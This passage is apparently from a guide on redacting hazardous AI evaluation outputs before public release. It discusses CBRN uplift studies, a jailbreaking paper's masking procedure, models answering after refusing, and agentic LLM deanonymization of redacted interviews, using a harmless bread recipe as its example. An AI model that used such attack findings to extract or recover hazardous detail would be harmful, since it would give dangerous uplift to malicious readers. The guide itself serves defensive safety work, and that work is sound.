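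*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, run by Amazon, with a better baseline. In it, 527 non-experts planned hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks using either a pre-release model or public tools such as web search. Experts graded the plans without knowing which tools had been used. An improvement counted as material uplift only if it was statistically significant, was equal to at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both when people used the model from the start and when they used it to revise an existing plan.

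Only the radiological plans met the test for uplift. Amazon then added safeguards, and on retesting the model no longer exceeded the thresholds. But in every field, experts judged some of the model's instruction to be at expert level or above, from 19% of cases in biology to 69% in chemistry. An answer can be as good as a specialist's and still add little to what people could have found without it. Nobody carried out the plans, so the experts' estimates of success are predictions. A model that helped with only one of the two kinds of planning would have failed the uplift test.

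### Questions to ask about each detailed passage

To decide what to do with a particular L2 passage, the invented group needs to ask questions about the passage itself, because none of these studies can settle that decision.

Errors in a passage are weak protection against misuse. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, told Hindustan Times that models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". A wrong step may waste a malicious reader's time, but a trained reader or a newer model may spot it. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, says that people with some university biology may benefit more than novices because they can spot such errors. If the group can't check the detail safely, it should assume that the detail is right. It should also check whether its score file has a column that rates each completion for accuracy.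 Readers could use those ratings to tell which completions to trust, so averages are safer to publish beside redacted text.

One test is counterfactual availability, which is how readily someone could get the same information if the group published nothing. Much of the disagreement between companies and their critics is about this. A completion may contain only public facts and still save someone weeks of work. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, Jasper Götting of the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio contrasts getting everything synthesized in one answer with "trying and probably failing to search for the pieces yourself". David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist who tested a chatbot, told the New York Times that it had answered questions he hadn't thought to ask, which no search engine would have done.

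Experts are also poor judges of what everyone knows. Nonlinear, an incubator for new charitable projects, warns in its reading notes on information hazards that information can be technically available without being widely known. Its example is the poisoning of Tylenol capsules, which had been feasible for years, but cases came in a cluster once the first received publicity. A fair test is to have a colleague from another field search for the specific detail, not just the topic, for an hour. If the colleague finds it in a standard textbook in the same form, redacting it makes other scientists' work harder and protects very little. The group should keep a private note of where the colleague found it, because a public citation would send readers there.

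A completion in a public repository stays the same even after the developer changes the model. Anyone may be able to get the same completion by putting the same prompts to the model on the day of release, but that could change later. Relman reported that the company had added safeguards after his tests, although he thought them inadequate.

Some passages give readers expertise that few people have. A method's main steps may be published while only the few people who have used it know what to do when a step fails. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about this kind of troubleshooting. Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took, novices with models scored 28%, and the latest models working alone scored between 55% and 61%, according to Hindustan Times. Scale Labs, which ran the novice study with SecureBio and university researchers, found that novices with models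 beat trained experts on several benchmarks. Across the study's eight sets of computer-based tasks, novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, a far larger effect than the laboratory trial found. Two sentences on why a step went wrong may therefore deserve more attention than a page of standard method. They can't rate above L2 on the BioDisclose scale, because they don't form a workflow.

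Responses that are harmless separately may also be dangerous together. Zhu and colleagues grade each response separately, but anyone who downloads the file gets all of them. The invented group ran each prompt ten times. Suppose one run gives the ingredients and amounts for the bread, another gives the order of the steps and the rising time, and a third gives the oven temperature and baking time. Their coverage is 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and none is a recipe, but together they fill all five slots. The group should therefore calculate the combined coverage of all completions to a prompt and to related prompts, and remove the same slots from every completion.

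How much a completed set of pieces matters is open to dispute. Olvera points out in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* that if seven steps must all succeed and each has a 50% chance, the whole attempt works less than 1% of the time. Text that raises three of those steps to 80% lifts the total to about 3%. Both sides can cite this calculation, because the attempt still almost always fails but succeeds about four times as often. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and that nobody tries twice.

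Finally, the severity scale can be too lenient at the bottom. Most L1 text is safe to publish, but one essay that Nonlinear summarises argues that the general idea may sometimes account for most of the danger, because seeing that something is possible can be harder than working out how to do it. A typical criminal might never think of the idea but could learn it from someone else. An L1 passage that proposes a misuse nobody on the team has seen before should go to a specialist before release.

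### Differences between fields

Amazon's results differed so much between fields that a finding in one is weak evidence about another. In chemistry, Gupta and colleagues found that the model did not improve the science of the plans. It helped more with the practical side when people revised an existing plan, although not enough to count as material uplift. In biology, the practical side showed the least uplift of all. Groups with chemical completions should therefore check for passages about obtaining supplies or avoiding attention, as well as for quantities and reaction conditions. Biological completions may contain such passages too. Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at MIT, told the New York Times that some chatbots had combined scientific knowledge with strategic planning. The BioDisclose levels would catch little of this, because Zhu and colleagues built them around laboratory detail.

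Chemical and biological methods remain usable indefinitely. A treatment or vaccine may make one pathogen less dangerous, but a method for working with that pathogen may also work with others. The group can set a date to reconsider such a redaction but shouldn't promise to lift it.

Software attacks differ in that they usually depend on a particular flaw, and they lose most of their value once the maker has fixed the flaw and users have installed the fix. Computer security has a norm, which Nonlinear also cites, of not publicising a vulnerability until there is a fix. A redaction can therefore have an end date. The group might write "withheld until six months after the vendor's fix" beside the placeholder, name the person who will check, and then publish the original. The Frontier Model Forum allows something similar for weaknesses in AI models, with 12 months as its example.

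The end date for a redaction should depend on the fix, not just a set date, because a vendor may take longer than expected and some devices never receive updates. If the completion also contains a general technique that works on other programs, or code that someone could adapt in an afternoon, the group can publish the details of the repaired flaw and keep the rest redacted.

Offensive language can usually be published with a warning at the top of the repository, and perhaps in a separate folder so that nobody opens it by accident. A slur or an insulting joke harms or upsets people who read it, but it doesn't give them the means to do anything dangerous, and people who build filters for abusive text need the actual words. Where a passage names a private person or gives an address, redaction makes sense to protect privacy.

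### The bread recipe, passage by passage

Suppose that baking bread were dangerous and that few people knew how to do it. The group could then treat its completions as follows.

| Passage | Level | What else matters | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I can't help with baking." | L0 | Nothing follows the refusal | Publish |
| "Yeast produces gas, which makes dough rise." | L1 | Any school textbook explains it | Publish |
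| "I can't help with baking, but most people use 220 °C for 35 minutes." | L2 | The refusal doesn't cancel the detail | Keep the refusal and replace both figures |
| The recipe with its nine figures replaced | L2 | The ingredients and the order of the steps remain | Replace those too, or publish only a summary |
| "Your loaf is flat because the water was too hot. Use 30 °C." | L2 | It saves the reader from needing an experienced baker | Replace the cause and the remedy; note that the model diagnosed a fault |
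| Three partial answers that together fill all five slots | L2 each | Combined coverage is 1 | Redact the same slots in all three |
| The full recipe | L3 | It could be followed as written | Withhold; publish its scores and a summary |
| Working code that overheats one brand of bread oven | L3 | The maker is preparing a fix | Withhold until a set period after the fix, then review |
| A string of insults about the reader's baking | L0 | Unpleasant, but no operational detail | Publish with a content warning |

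## Writing and running the redaction script

The invented group has 2,400 completions, plus scores, logs and notebooks that may repeat parts of them, so it needs a program to apply its redaction decisions consistently. The program reads the private files and writes a separate public copy. It leaves the originals unchanged because the group needs them to check the redaction and may later share them with approved researchers.

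### 1. List every copy of the text

A completion starts out in one results file but soon turns up elsewhere.

| Place | How dangerous text gets there |
|---|---|
| Result files | The evaluation program saves each completion, often once per run and again in a merged file |
| Judge explanations | A judge quotes the sentence behind its score |
| Reasoning traces | Some models write out their working before they answer, and the working may hold detail that the answer leaves out |
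| Tool outputs | The model fetches a web page or runs a program, and the log keeps the result |
| Notebook cells | A notebook saves each cell's output in the same file as the code |
| Cached API replies | The evaluation program keeps the model's raw replies so that a rerun costs nothing |
| Figures | A chart or screenshot shows a sample completion; in a PDF, readers may be able to select the text under a black box |
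| Experiment trackers | Online services that record each run may store sample outputs |
| Old versions | Git and Hugging Face keep earlier versions of files |

A made-up word helps to find forgotten copies of the model's outputs. Before the evaluation starts, someone adds a harmless prompt whose answer has to contain, say, "brindleloaf". Afterwards they search every folder, cache and online account for it. A text search won't find the word inside an image or a compressed file, so a person has to open those.

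Links and source lists can also lead readers back to what the group removed. For *DeEscalWild*, Hasan, Charu and colleagues (2026) published 1,500 anonymised transcripts of encounters between police and civilians but withheld the audio and video. The paper lists the 23 public social-media sources of the recordings, so a determined reader might still find an original by searching for a line of dialogue. An evaluation log has the same weakness if it omits a fetched web page but keeps the address.

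Old versions are the easiest copies to overlook. Git, which most research groups use to track changes to their code, keeps every version that anyone has saved to its record. If the group deletes a completions file, earlier versions stay in the history, and anyone who copies the whole repository gets them. Hugging Face, a site where researchers publish models and datasets, uses Git too. The group could rewrite the history, but that wouldn't affect copies other people had already downloaded. It's simpler to create a new repository with no history and put only the public copy in it. If the dangerous text has already been online, the group should remove it but assume that somebody has it.

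### 2. Build the public copy from permitted fields

Building the public copy from a list of permitted fields is safer than duplicating the private results and deleting the dangerous columns, because anything nobody has approved stays out. With a deletion list, if a software update starts saving the model's reasoning under a new name that isn't on the list, the reasoning ends up in the public copy.

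```
PERMITTED = record_id, model_id, status, severity_level

for each record in the private results:
    start an empty public record
    copy only the PERMITTED fields into it
    add redact(completion)
    write it to the new public folder
```

Each record in BioDisclose, the biology benchmark from the previous section, has 18 fields, and each field needs a decision. Zhu and colleagues would release the severity labels and status indicators without the raw text, so that other people can repeat the statistics. At least four fields can contain dangerous detail: the prompt, the response, the definitions of the critical details, and the items graders use to check an answer. Redacting only the response would leave the other three in the published data.

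The script should check each field's values as well as its name, because an approved field can still contain unsafe text. An error field, for example, normally holds a short code but may contain the whole reply that caused the error. A score should have to be a number, and a status should have to be one of a few fixed words. Any free text goes through redaction. File names need the same check, since some programs build them from the first words of the prompt. Zhu and colleagues avoid this with codes such as C1-S1-AF-V2, which stand for the subject, the scenario, and the framing and wording of the prompt.

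### 3. Mark the dangerous spans

A span is a continuous stretch of text, such as "220 °C" or a whole sentence. The script collects spans from fixed rules and a language model, and then a person reviews them.

```
spans = spans found by rules + spans found by the model
if the rules or the model failed:
    send the record to a person and publish nothing yet
merge overlapping spans
a person adds, widens or rejects spans
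```

The script applies rules first because they take little compute and give the same result every time. A rule might match any number followed by "g", "°C" or "minutes". It would catch all nine figures in the bread recipe but miss "half a kilo", "leave it overnight", and every ingredient. A model can catch these because it takes the surrounding words into account.

It is safest to have the model list the text to redact and let ordinary code replace it. *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* (Burkin, 2026) describes a tool for medical notes that works this way. The tool sends the model about 2,000 characters at a time, with an overlap of 200 so that a detail at the edge of one piece appears whole in the next. The model returns a list of texts with their types, and the program finds every occurrence of each one in the note. The tool combines the findings of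 all its detectors and returns nothing if any detector fails.

When the model lists text that it has invented or reworded, Burkin's tool can't find that text in the note and ignores it. The hypothetical group should send such cases to a person instead, because reworded text may be a real detail that the model copied badly.

#### A published masking procedure

In *Benign-to-Toxic Jailbreaking*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) masked harmful model outputs before publishing samples. They gave each response to OpenAI's GPT-4o and told it to replace only harmful words or short phrases with [MASKED]. A person then reviewed the results. The paper prints the users' prompts in full, and the researchers did not mask any word in a response that also appeared in its prompt.

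Leaving the prompt's words unmasked in the response makes the exchange easier to follow, and readers can already see those words in the prompt. But a word can reveal more in an answer than in a question. Suppose someone asks whether bread needs flour, yeast, salt, sugar or eggs. If "flour", "yeast" and "salt" stayed wherever the model used them in the masked answer, a reader would learn which ingredients were right and when to add each one.

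Matching on words alone can also expose details unrelated to the question. If the prompt asks for a loaf "in under 30 minutes", the script exempts the number 30 from redaction, and the water temperature of 30 °C stays in the answer. The group should judge each span by what it discloses in the answer, and redact the prompt too if it supplies part of the procedure.

Kim and colleagues used one label for both offensive language and dangerous instructions. Masking single words or short phrases also tends to leave the verbs and the order of the steps visible. Kim and colleagues don't report how much GPT-4o missed or how often the reviewer corrected it, so their procedure is a useful but untested example.

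#### What medical redaction shows about error rates

Hospitals have to remove names, dates, places and numbers from notes before sharing them for research, and people have measured how well software does this. The two measures that matter are recall, the share of sensitive details the software found, and precision, the share of its redactions that were correct.

Palacios, Neeley and colleagues (2026), in *Institution-Specific LLM Prompting Recovers PHI*, compared tools on 100 notes from a children's cancer service, in which human annotators had marked 5,322 sensitive spans. Burkin used nurses' notes from another hospital. The patterns in the table are the kind of fixed rules described above.

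| Notes | Tool | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Children's cancer (Palacios and colleagues) | Patterns alone | 57.4% | 96.4% |
| | OpenMed PII, a model trained to find personal details | 80.1% | 69.4% |
| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 96.0% | 88.3% |
| | DeepSeek V3.2 | 98.3% | 69.8% |
| Nursing (Burkin) | Patterns alone | 25.7% | 87.1% |
| | A model trained on clinical notes | 87.0% | 58.3% |
| | A language model on one workstation | 95.6% | 87.6% |
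| | The clinical and language models together | 98.7% | 57.1% |

The two halves of the table aren't directly comparable, because the notes and the scoring differ, but both show that rules alone miss a great deal. Burkin's figures also show why combining detectors helps. The clinical model was worse overall than the language model, but it found 19 of the 23 places the language model had missed.

A tool with 96% recall can still miss something in many recipes, because each recipe has many details. If the tool has a 96% chance of finding each of the nine figures in the bread recipe, and the errors are independent, its chance of finding all nine is 0.96⁹, or about 69%. Nearly a third of such recipes would keep at least one figure.

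Burkin's measure is also lenient, because it counts a span as found if the redaction covers any part of it. Covering "°C" and leaving "220" would count as a success. On a set of hospital discharge summaries, an older tool called Philter redacted at least part of 99.4% of the sensitive spans but covered only 83.3% of their characters.

Averages can also hide weak categories. Posada, Love and colleagues (2026) found in *SHIELD* that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 98% of dates in clinical notes but only 66% of locations. Dates made up 72% of the sensitive spans in the cancer notes, so a tool could score well on those notes by catching dates and still be poor at everything else. The invented group should measure recall separately for quantities, materials, conditions and steps.

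Operational detail is probably harder to find than personal detail, because an instruction such as "stop kneading when the dough springs back" has no recognizable format, as a date does. The nearest medical equivalent is a local term that identifies a patient only to people who know the hospital, such as the abbreviation "TCH" for Texas Children's Hospital. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 61 of these terms with a general prompt, and 13 after Palacios and colleagues named the kinds to look for. They had found those kinds by studying errors on the same notes, so the gain would probably be smaller on other notes.

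The critical-detail slots from the previous section are a natural addition to the prompt for redacting dangerous completions, but the group would then have to keep the prompt as private as the slots. The group can still publish a version with harmless examples. Burkin's prompt contains forty short fictional notes with their answers, and twelve of the notes have nothing to redact.

#### What the human reviewer adds

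The human reviewer's main job is to find what the rules and the model missed, so they need to read the whole completion, not only the highlighted parts. People miss things too. The language models in the cancer-note study redacted 414 items that the human annotators hadn't marked, and all 49 that an expert checked were sensitive. On ten notes picked because the models and annotators disagreed most, correcting the annotations cut the measured recall of the general prompt from 97.2% to 84.7%, because the model had missed the same local terms as the annotators.

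A model is a poor substitute for a person when checking its own findings. When Burkin had the language model review the spans it had just listed, the model rejected so many correct ones that recall fell by 24.6 percentage points, while precision rose by only 3.3. Palacios and colleagues tried 14 arrangements with several passes or several models, and none beat a single pass with a good prompt on a score that combines recall and precision. In the invented group's script, a model may therefore add spans, but only a person may reject them.

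### 4. Insert typed placeholders

A typed placeholder shows what kind of detail is missing. Hasan and colleagues used labels such as [CIVILIAN_NAME] and [LOCATION], which are more informative than [MASKED]. Another researcher can still count how often a model gave a quantity without seeing the quantities.

A placeholder's type can itself be a clue, though. [TEMPERATURE] shows that temperature matters at some step in the procedure, while [CONDITION] could stand for a temperature, a time or a pressure. The group should use the broadest type that still lets readers do the analysis in the paper.

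Lettered placeholders raise a similar problem. If [MATERIAL A] replaces "flour" every time, the text is easier to follow, but readers can also see how many materials there are and when each one comes back. Where the order of the steps is part of the danger, one placeholder should cover the whole passage. The recipe and the advice about the flat loaf would become:

> Mix [MATERIALS]. [STEPS].

> Your loaf is flat because [CAUSE]. [REMEDY].

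Every placeholder of a given type should have the same length, whatever it replaces, because nine blanks strongly hint at a nine-letter word. The script should also check whether the original completion contains text in square brackets. Models often write templates with gaps like "[your name]", which readers would mistake for redactions.

Medical groups sometimes insert realistic fakes instead, so that a real name the software missed is hard to pick out among the invented ones. This would be a bad idea for dangerous procedures, because instructions with invented quantities still look complete and somebody might follow them. Other scientists also couldn't tell which numbers came from the model.

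### 5. Compare the public text with the original

Some scripts ask a model to return the full text with the sensitive parts replaced. The model may also tidy a sentence, correct a mistake or drop a paragraph. Aghakasiri, Zambare and colleagues (2025), in *Not What the Doctor Ordered*, warn that models that process a whole note at once may make changes unrelated to the redaction. This would be serious in an evaluation dataset, because the exact words are the evidence. If the script made a refusal slightly firmer, for example, it could change a reader's view of the model being evaluated.

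The group can catch every such change by reversing the redaction in private.

```
restored = public text, with each placeholder swapped
           for the span it replaced
if restored is not identical to the original:
    stop, and print the record number only
```

If the two texts match exactly, the script removed the marked spans and changed nothing else. It may still have removed too little, so a second check searches the whole public copy for each removed string. This would find, for example, a temperature that the group redacted in a completion but left in a judge's comment. Burkin's tool has a similar guard, which blocks any output that still contains a known identifier, although he didn't test it in the study. A short string like "10" will appear in many places, so a person has to review the matches.

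The group should also keep a small set of bread completions with the correct redactions marked, and run the script on them after every change to the code. This will quickly show whether a new rule has broken an old one.

### 6. Log each decision

The log records what happened to each span and why:

```
record 0417 | characters 212-217 | QUANTITY | found by rule 3
confirmed by second reader | reason: L2, fills slot 2
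```

The redaction log leaves out the removed text, because including it would make the log another dangerous file. Error messages can also expose this text, since many programs print the line that caused a crash. In Burkin's tool, the detectors return only positions and types, so neither logs nor error messages can contain text from the note.

The log should also include spans that a person decided to keep, with the reason, so that a second reader can check those decisions. It should record the versions of the rules, the prompt and the model, because a company can change a hosted model without changing its name. The detailed log stays private because its character positions reveal the length of each missing word, but the group can publish totals by type and reason. The counts in the sample NeurIPS answer would come from this log.

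### How many dangerous completions a grader misses

If an automatic grader chooses which completions the script redacts, some dangerous ones will be published unredacted. The BioDisclose results can be used to estimate roughly how many.

The grader marked 866 of the 2,400 responses as L2 or L3. Its precision at this boundary was 0.854 and its recall was 0.911.

correctly flagged = 866 × 0.854 ≈ 740

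truly detailed = 740 / 0.911 ≈ 812

missed = 812 − 740 ≈ 72

About 126 of the flagged responses were false alarms, which took the group some time to read. The 72 misses are more worrying, because a group that trusted the grader would publish them after only a routine check. Of the 1,534 unflagged responses, 93 contain no text because the provider blocked the request, and the misses would make up about one in 20 of the rest.

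The estimate is rough because Zhu and colleagues measured the grader on a stratified sample of 250 responses. They deliberately took responses from every level, because a random sample would have contained very few L3 responses. But precision and recall depend on the mix of cases, which differs between the sample and the full set.

A worked example shows how much this can matter. Zhu and colleagues don't give the counts behind their two rates, but the grader must have missed either four or eight detailed responses in the sample, because no other whole number fits both rates and its overall accuracy of 91.2%. The example assumes that it missed eight, and that the sample contained 77 responses the grader had labelled L0 and 77 it had labelled L1.

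- If all eight misses carried the label L1, the miss rate for that label is 8/77. The full set has 123 responses labelled L1, so about 13 of them would be misses.
- If all eight carried the label L0, the same rate applies to 1,411 responses, and about 147 would be misses.

The published rates would be the same either way. The difficulty of distinguishing L1 from L2 makes the lower figure more plausible, but eight cases are too few to confirm it.

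The hypothetical group can get a better figure by drawing a random sample of the responses its own grader didn't flag. If a person reads 300 and finds no misses, the true rate is probably below 3 in 300, or 1%, by the statistical rule of three, which holds with about 95% confidence. If the sample turns up any misses, the group should read everything. At 500 tokens each, 2,400 completions come to roughly 900,000 words, or 60 hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Two people could do that in a couple of weeks, and it's hard to justify doing less for a release of this size.

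### Masking too much

High recall often means removing harmless text as well. On the cancer notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 679 redactions that matched nothing the annotators had marked. Kimi K2.5 made 3,251 such redactions and found barely more of the real details. The expert check showed that some of these redactions were correct, but thousands of extra ones can still spoil a dataset. When Aghakasiri and colleagues had doctors assess the effects of wrong redactions, the doctors rated most of the resulting changes to clinical information as serious, even for the best models.

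Low precision does less damage when sensitive details are rare. Burkin's most cautious setup had a precision of only 54% on the nursing notes, but it removed 0.57% of the ordinary text. A dangerous completion may consist largely of quantities, materials and steps, so the same precision could leave little to read.

Models mask less if the prompt gives examples of what to keep. Palacios and colleagues added pairs of wrong and right redactions for the harmless text that models most often removed. When the prompt included both these pairs and the kinds of local term, Kimi's precision rose from 61.3% to 81.6%. The pairs lowered Claude Sonnet 4.6's recall by 0.6 percentage points. The invented group could base its pairs on the harmless figures from the previous section, such as the weight of a supermarket loaf. The pairs should also protect refusals, because readers need to see where the model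 declined and where it went on to answer anyway.

### When a model refuses to redact

A model trained to avoid dangerous subjects may refuse to process the text that most needs redacting. Zhu and colleagues tried a language model as a judge but didn't rely on it for their main results, partly because it might refuse to assess sensitive content. Their model was scoring text rather than redacting it, but a redaction model could refuse for the same reason.

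The script must never treat a refusal as "nothing found". Palacios and colleagues counted every sensitive detail in a note as missed if the model returned nothing or less than half the note's length. A strict output format can hide a refusal, because a model that can only return a list may return an empty one for text it refuses to process. The group can guard against this by sending a person every L2 or L3 completion for which the model returns an empty list, and should expect these cases to be among the worst in the file.

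### Keeping hazardous text off outside services

Kim and colleagues used a model that runs on OpenAI's computers, so they had to send OpenAI the unmasked text. A hosted service may store what it receives, let staff review it, or use it for training. Sending the text may also break a non-disclosure agreement or the service's terms. If the completions came from the same company's model, that company has already received them, so the added risk is smaller. Sending them to a second company creates a new copy outside the group's control.

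Burkin notes that data agreements and hospital policies often bar people from sending patient notes to hosted models. His language model ran on a single workstation with a 16 GB graphics card and took 0.4 seconds per nursing note. Palacios and colleagues did use a hosted service, but under a medical-privacy contract that prohibited the provider from keeping the text or training on it. A university group without such a contract should run the model on its own machine, disconnected from the internet if possible, even though a smaller model may miss more details that people then have to find.

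The script's author can also leak the text by using an AI coding assistant, which reads the files in a project and sends parts of them to a company's servers. Burkin wrote his tool with one but kept the notes away from it. The assistant could run the evaluation but saw only counts and rates. He read the missed details himself and described them to the assistant with fictional examples. An audit of its session logs later found no text from the notes, and he has since blocked its access to the data. The invented group could take the same precaution by developing the script in a folder that contains only bread recipes, then running it on the real completions on a machine without an assistant.

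## Testing whether the removed detail can be recovered

A redaction script can remove every span on its list and still leave a reader able to work out what was there. Here is a line from a bread recipe after redaction:

> Leave the dough for [CONDITION], until it has doubled in size, then bake it until the crust is brown.

Anyone who has baked will guess an hour or two in a warm kitchen, and the signs to watch for are still in the text. Before uploading anything, the invented group should ask people who haven't seen the originals to try to recover the removed details.

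The best measurements of how often removed detail can be recovered come from research on personal data, in which people try to recover names and identities from sanitized text. These measurements apply only partly to redacted procedures. Someone identifying a patient needs the exact name, but a procedure can work with approximate values, as when a baker uses 300 g of water instead of 320 g. A test that counts only exact matches therefore understates what a reader can get from a redacted procedure. However, an obscure procedure may be harder to recover than an identity, because most people have left traces on the web to match against and the procedure may not appear there at all.

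### Guessing from the surrounding words

Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, measured how well a language model restores details removed from documents. They took three sets of documents with names, places, dates and similar details masked, and had a small model restore the details one at a time. In most of the tests, a search tool first fetched relevant passages from a store of background documents. The table gives the share of masked details that the model restored exactly, depending on what the store held.

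| Background documents | Wikipedia biographies | Court rulings | Synthetic clinical notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.3% | 0.8% | 18.3% |
| General material | 7.6% | 11.3% | 18.9% |
| Also the originals of the other documents | 9.6% | 14.3% | 42.3% |
| Also the original of this document | 80.1% | 66.0% | 90.9% |

The top row is less reassuring than it looks, because the model was tiny by current standards and near misses didn't count. A larger model also restored under 1% of the spans in the court rulings exactly, but about a quarter of the words it proposed were in the original. Charpentier and Lison also found common kinds of detail, such as places and numbers, easier to restore than unique ones such as names. The quantities and times in a procedure are closer to the easy kind. However, the biographies and rulings are public, so the originals may have been in the models' training data,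 which would have made recovery easier.

Checking whether redacted words can be restored is also a narrow test, because a reader may infer a fact without recovering the exact word. Jeon, Kim and Shin (2026) tested for facts instead in *RedacBench*. They collected 514 essays and emails, wrote 187 policies on what to keep secret, and listed 8,053 facts that a reader could infer from the texts. After each redaction, a model checked which facts a reader could still infer. Masking words and phrases removed only 36% to 52% of the sensitive facts, depending on the model that did the masking. The most thorough method, in which a model rewrote the text twice, removed 80.9% of the sensitive facts but kept only 37.6% of the harmless ones.

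These policies resemble the group's task more than name removal does, since they describe a subject to protect and leave the redactor to recognise it. The masking result is a reason to avoid placeholders that cover single words. Jeon and colleagues didn't test broad placeholders such as [STEPS], which replace whole passages. They found that a small model removed 55.2% of the sensitive facts when it received a text piece by piece, compared with 64.1% when it received the whole text, because the clue that something was sensitive sometimes came later. A 500-token completion is short enough for the script to process whole.

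*A False Sense of Privacy* (Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2025) reports that 74% of the information in patient descriptions from medical exam questions was still available after a commercial Microsoft tool had removed personal details. In the test, a simulated attacker uses three known facts about a patient to pick out a record, then learns whatever else it contains. Untouched text scores only 85% on the same measure, so the tool cut the leakage by 11 percentage points. A leakage figure therefore needs a baseline beside it. The tool was built to find names and addresses, and most of what stayed in the text was symptoms and history, so the result is weak evidence about a tool aimed at the right details. Xin and colleagues also tried a score based on word overlap, which rated the untouched text 0.71 on a privacy scale from 0 to 1, so the group shouldn't judge its redaction by how many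 words have changed.

Removing more text makes the missing detail harder to recover, but it can leave too little to study. Gusain and Leith (2025), in *Improving Privacy Benefits of Redaction*, note that one earlier approach could require masking almost 80% of the words for reasonable privacy. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that nobody can fully specify what to remove from free text, because whether a passage is sensitive depends on context. The group can measure how often its redaction fails, but it can't prove that no dangerous detail is left.

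### Leaks from one record to another

The bottom row of the table covers the case where the original is available somewhere else. A forgotten duplicate in the release has the same effect. In early 2026 the US Justice Department published about three million pages of files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, in which victims' names were supposed to be blacked out. Reporters found names that were redacted in one document but exposed in another version of the same file, according to Associated Press' *Government says it’s fixing redactions in Epstein-related files* (2026). In other cases a first name survived in one document and the last name in another, as NPR's *DOJ admits redaction errors in Epstein docs* (2026) reported. A reviewer who saw only one of the two documents might reasonably have approved it.

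The group's release has the same weakness because the group ran every prompt ten times. The script searches the public copy for each string it removed, but it misses details that another completion words differently. If two completions have different gaps, a reader can also use each to fill in the other, so the group removes the same slots from every completion to a prompt. In the clinical notes, adding the originals of the other notes raised exact recovery from 18.9% to 42.3%. Many of those notes concerned the same patient, much as ten completions answer the same prompt.

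Small leak rates add up quickly across related records. BioDisclose, the biology benchmark, has 20 prompt variants for each scenario. Suppose that each variant's response has a 5% chance of leaking a particular detail after redaction. If the leaks are independent, then:

chance of at least one leak = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If a redaction works on 95% of responses and a scenario has 20 variants, there is a 64% chance that at least one response leaks the detail. With five models answering every variant, as in BioDisclose, each scenario has 100 responses and the chance rises to over 99%. To keep the risk for 20 variants below 5%, the group would need a leak rate of about 1 in 390 responses.

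Independence is a strong assumption here. Zhu and colleagues call the 20 prompts "related observations rather than independent samples", because all of them pursue the same aim. If the script misses an unusual phrase wherever it occurs, every response containing that phrase will leak. The chance that at least one response leaks is 5% if all 20 always leak together, and 100% if no two ever do. The group can't know the true figure in advance, so it should test related records together.

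The information needed to recover a removed detail may also be outside the release. In December 2025 Anthropic published 1,250 partly redacted interviews about how people use AI at work. *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers* (Li, 2026) used a model with web search to look for the publications discussed in 24 interviews with scientists, chosen because they seemed to mention published work. The model found the right publication for six. Each attempt cost less than $0.50 and took about four minutes. In several interviews, the project could be identified only by combining answers. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026), a second team searched for 33 of the scientists and identified nine, according to *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026).

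Wen and Li then searched for all 1,250 participants and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. Nobody outside Anthropic could say how many they had missed, so they wrote 822 synthetic interviews based on real people whose identities they knew. The strongest models identified nearly half. Wen and Li took a sample of the interviews that models had identified and masked the names of people, places and organisations. At least one model still identified 85.3% of the sample. That figure overstates the risk for a typical interview, because the sample contained only the easier cases and a success by any model counted. Counting any success is still realistic, because a data release faces several attackers and only one has to succeed.

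If the model drew on a published paper for a procedure, the text left after redaction may describe the paper well enough for a reader to find it. The group should therefore remove the name of an unusual technique, even if the name gives no instructions.

### Regenerating the completion

A release can also contain what a reader needs to regenerate a redacted completion. If the prompt, the model's name and the settings are all public, the redaction may achieve very little. The risk is greatest with an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, because its developer can't add safeguards to copies that other people already hold.

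The temperature setting controls how much chance enters the choice of each token. At zero, the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should give the same text every time. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) shows that rounding differences can make runs diverge even at temperature zero. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that above zero, such differences can change the text significantly, though short answers and answers where the model is nearly certain of each token vary less.

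Variation between a model's completions is a nuisance for scientists and offers little protection. A second bread recipe may share no sentence with the first and still give the same oven temperature. The research group can estimate the risk of recovery from the completions it already has. If eight of the ten completions to a prompt contain the temperature, a stranger with the prompt and the model will probably get it on the first try. If the true rate is only 20%, the chance of getting it at least once in ten tries is still 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

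The group therefore has to judge prompts, settings and completions together. Zhu and colleagues, who ran their models at temperature zero, restrict the high-risk prompts as well as the most severe responses. They publish templates in which placeholders replace the harmful aim and the technical content, so other researchers can see how the test worked but can't run it as published. If the group withholds a prompt, it can usually publish the settings, which are of little use without the prompt.

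A prompt that works on a hosted model today may fail next month, but the group shouldn't count on that. Withholding the prompt protects little if a plain question gets the same answer. In that case, the useful step is to tell the model's developer, and the group should not present its redaction as a strong safeguard.

### A test to run before release

The test needs a few people, some harmless planted text, and a pass mark that the group writes down before anyone starts.

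1. **Assemble the release as a stranger would see it.** This includes the prompts, charts, file names and a draft of the paper. Activations need a separate test for inversion, because reviewers can't read them.
2. **Plant harmless markers.** The group writes bread records with invented details, such as "rest the dough for 47 minutes beside a blue lantern", and runs them through the script with the real completions. Afterwards it counts how many of the invented details survive. The markers go in extra records, because editing real completions would spoil the evidence, and the group deletes them before release.
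3. **Find at least two reviewers who have not seen the originals.** One should know the field. Anyone who has read the original recipe will see 220 °C in every gap and can't judge what a stranger would guess.
4. **Get a baseline.** Reviewers first write down what they would guess from the topic alone. Then they read all the public records for a scenario together, with web search allowed, and write a guess for each missing detail and how sure they are.
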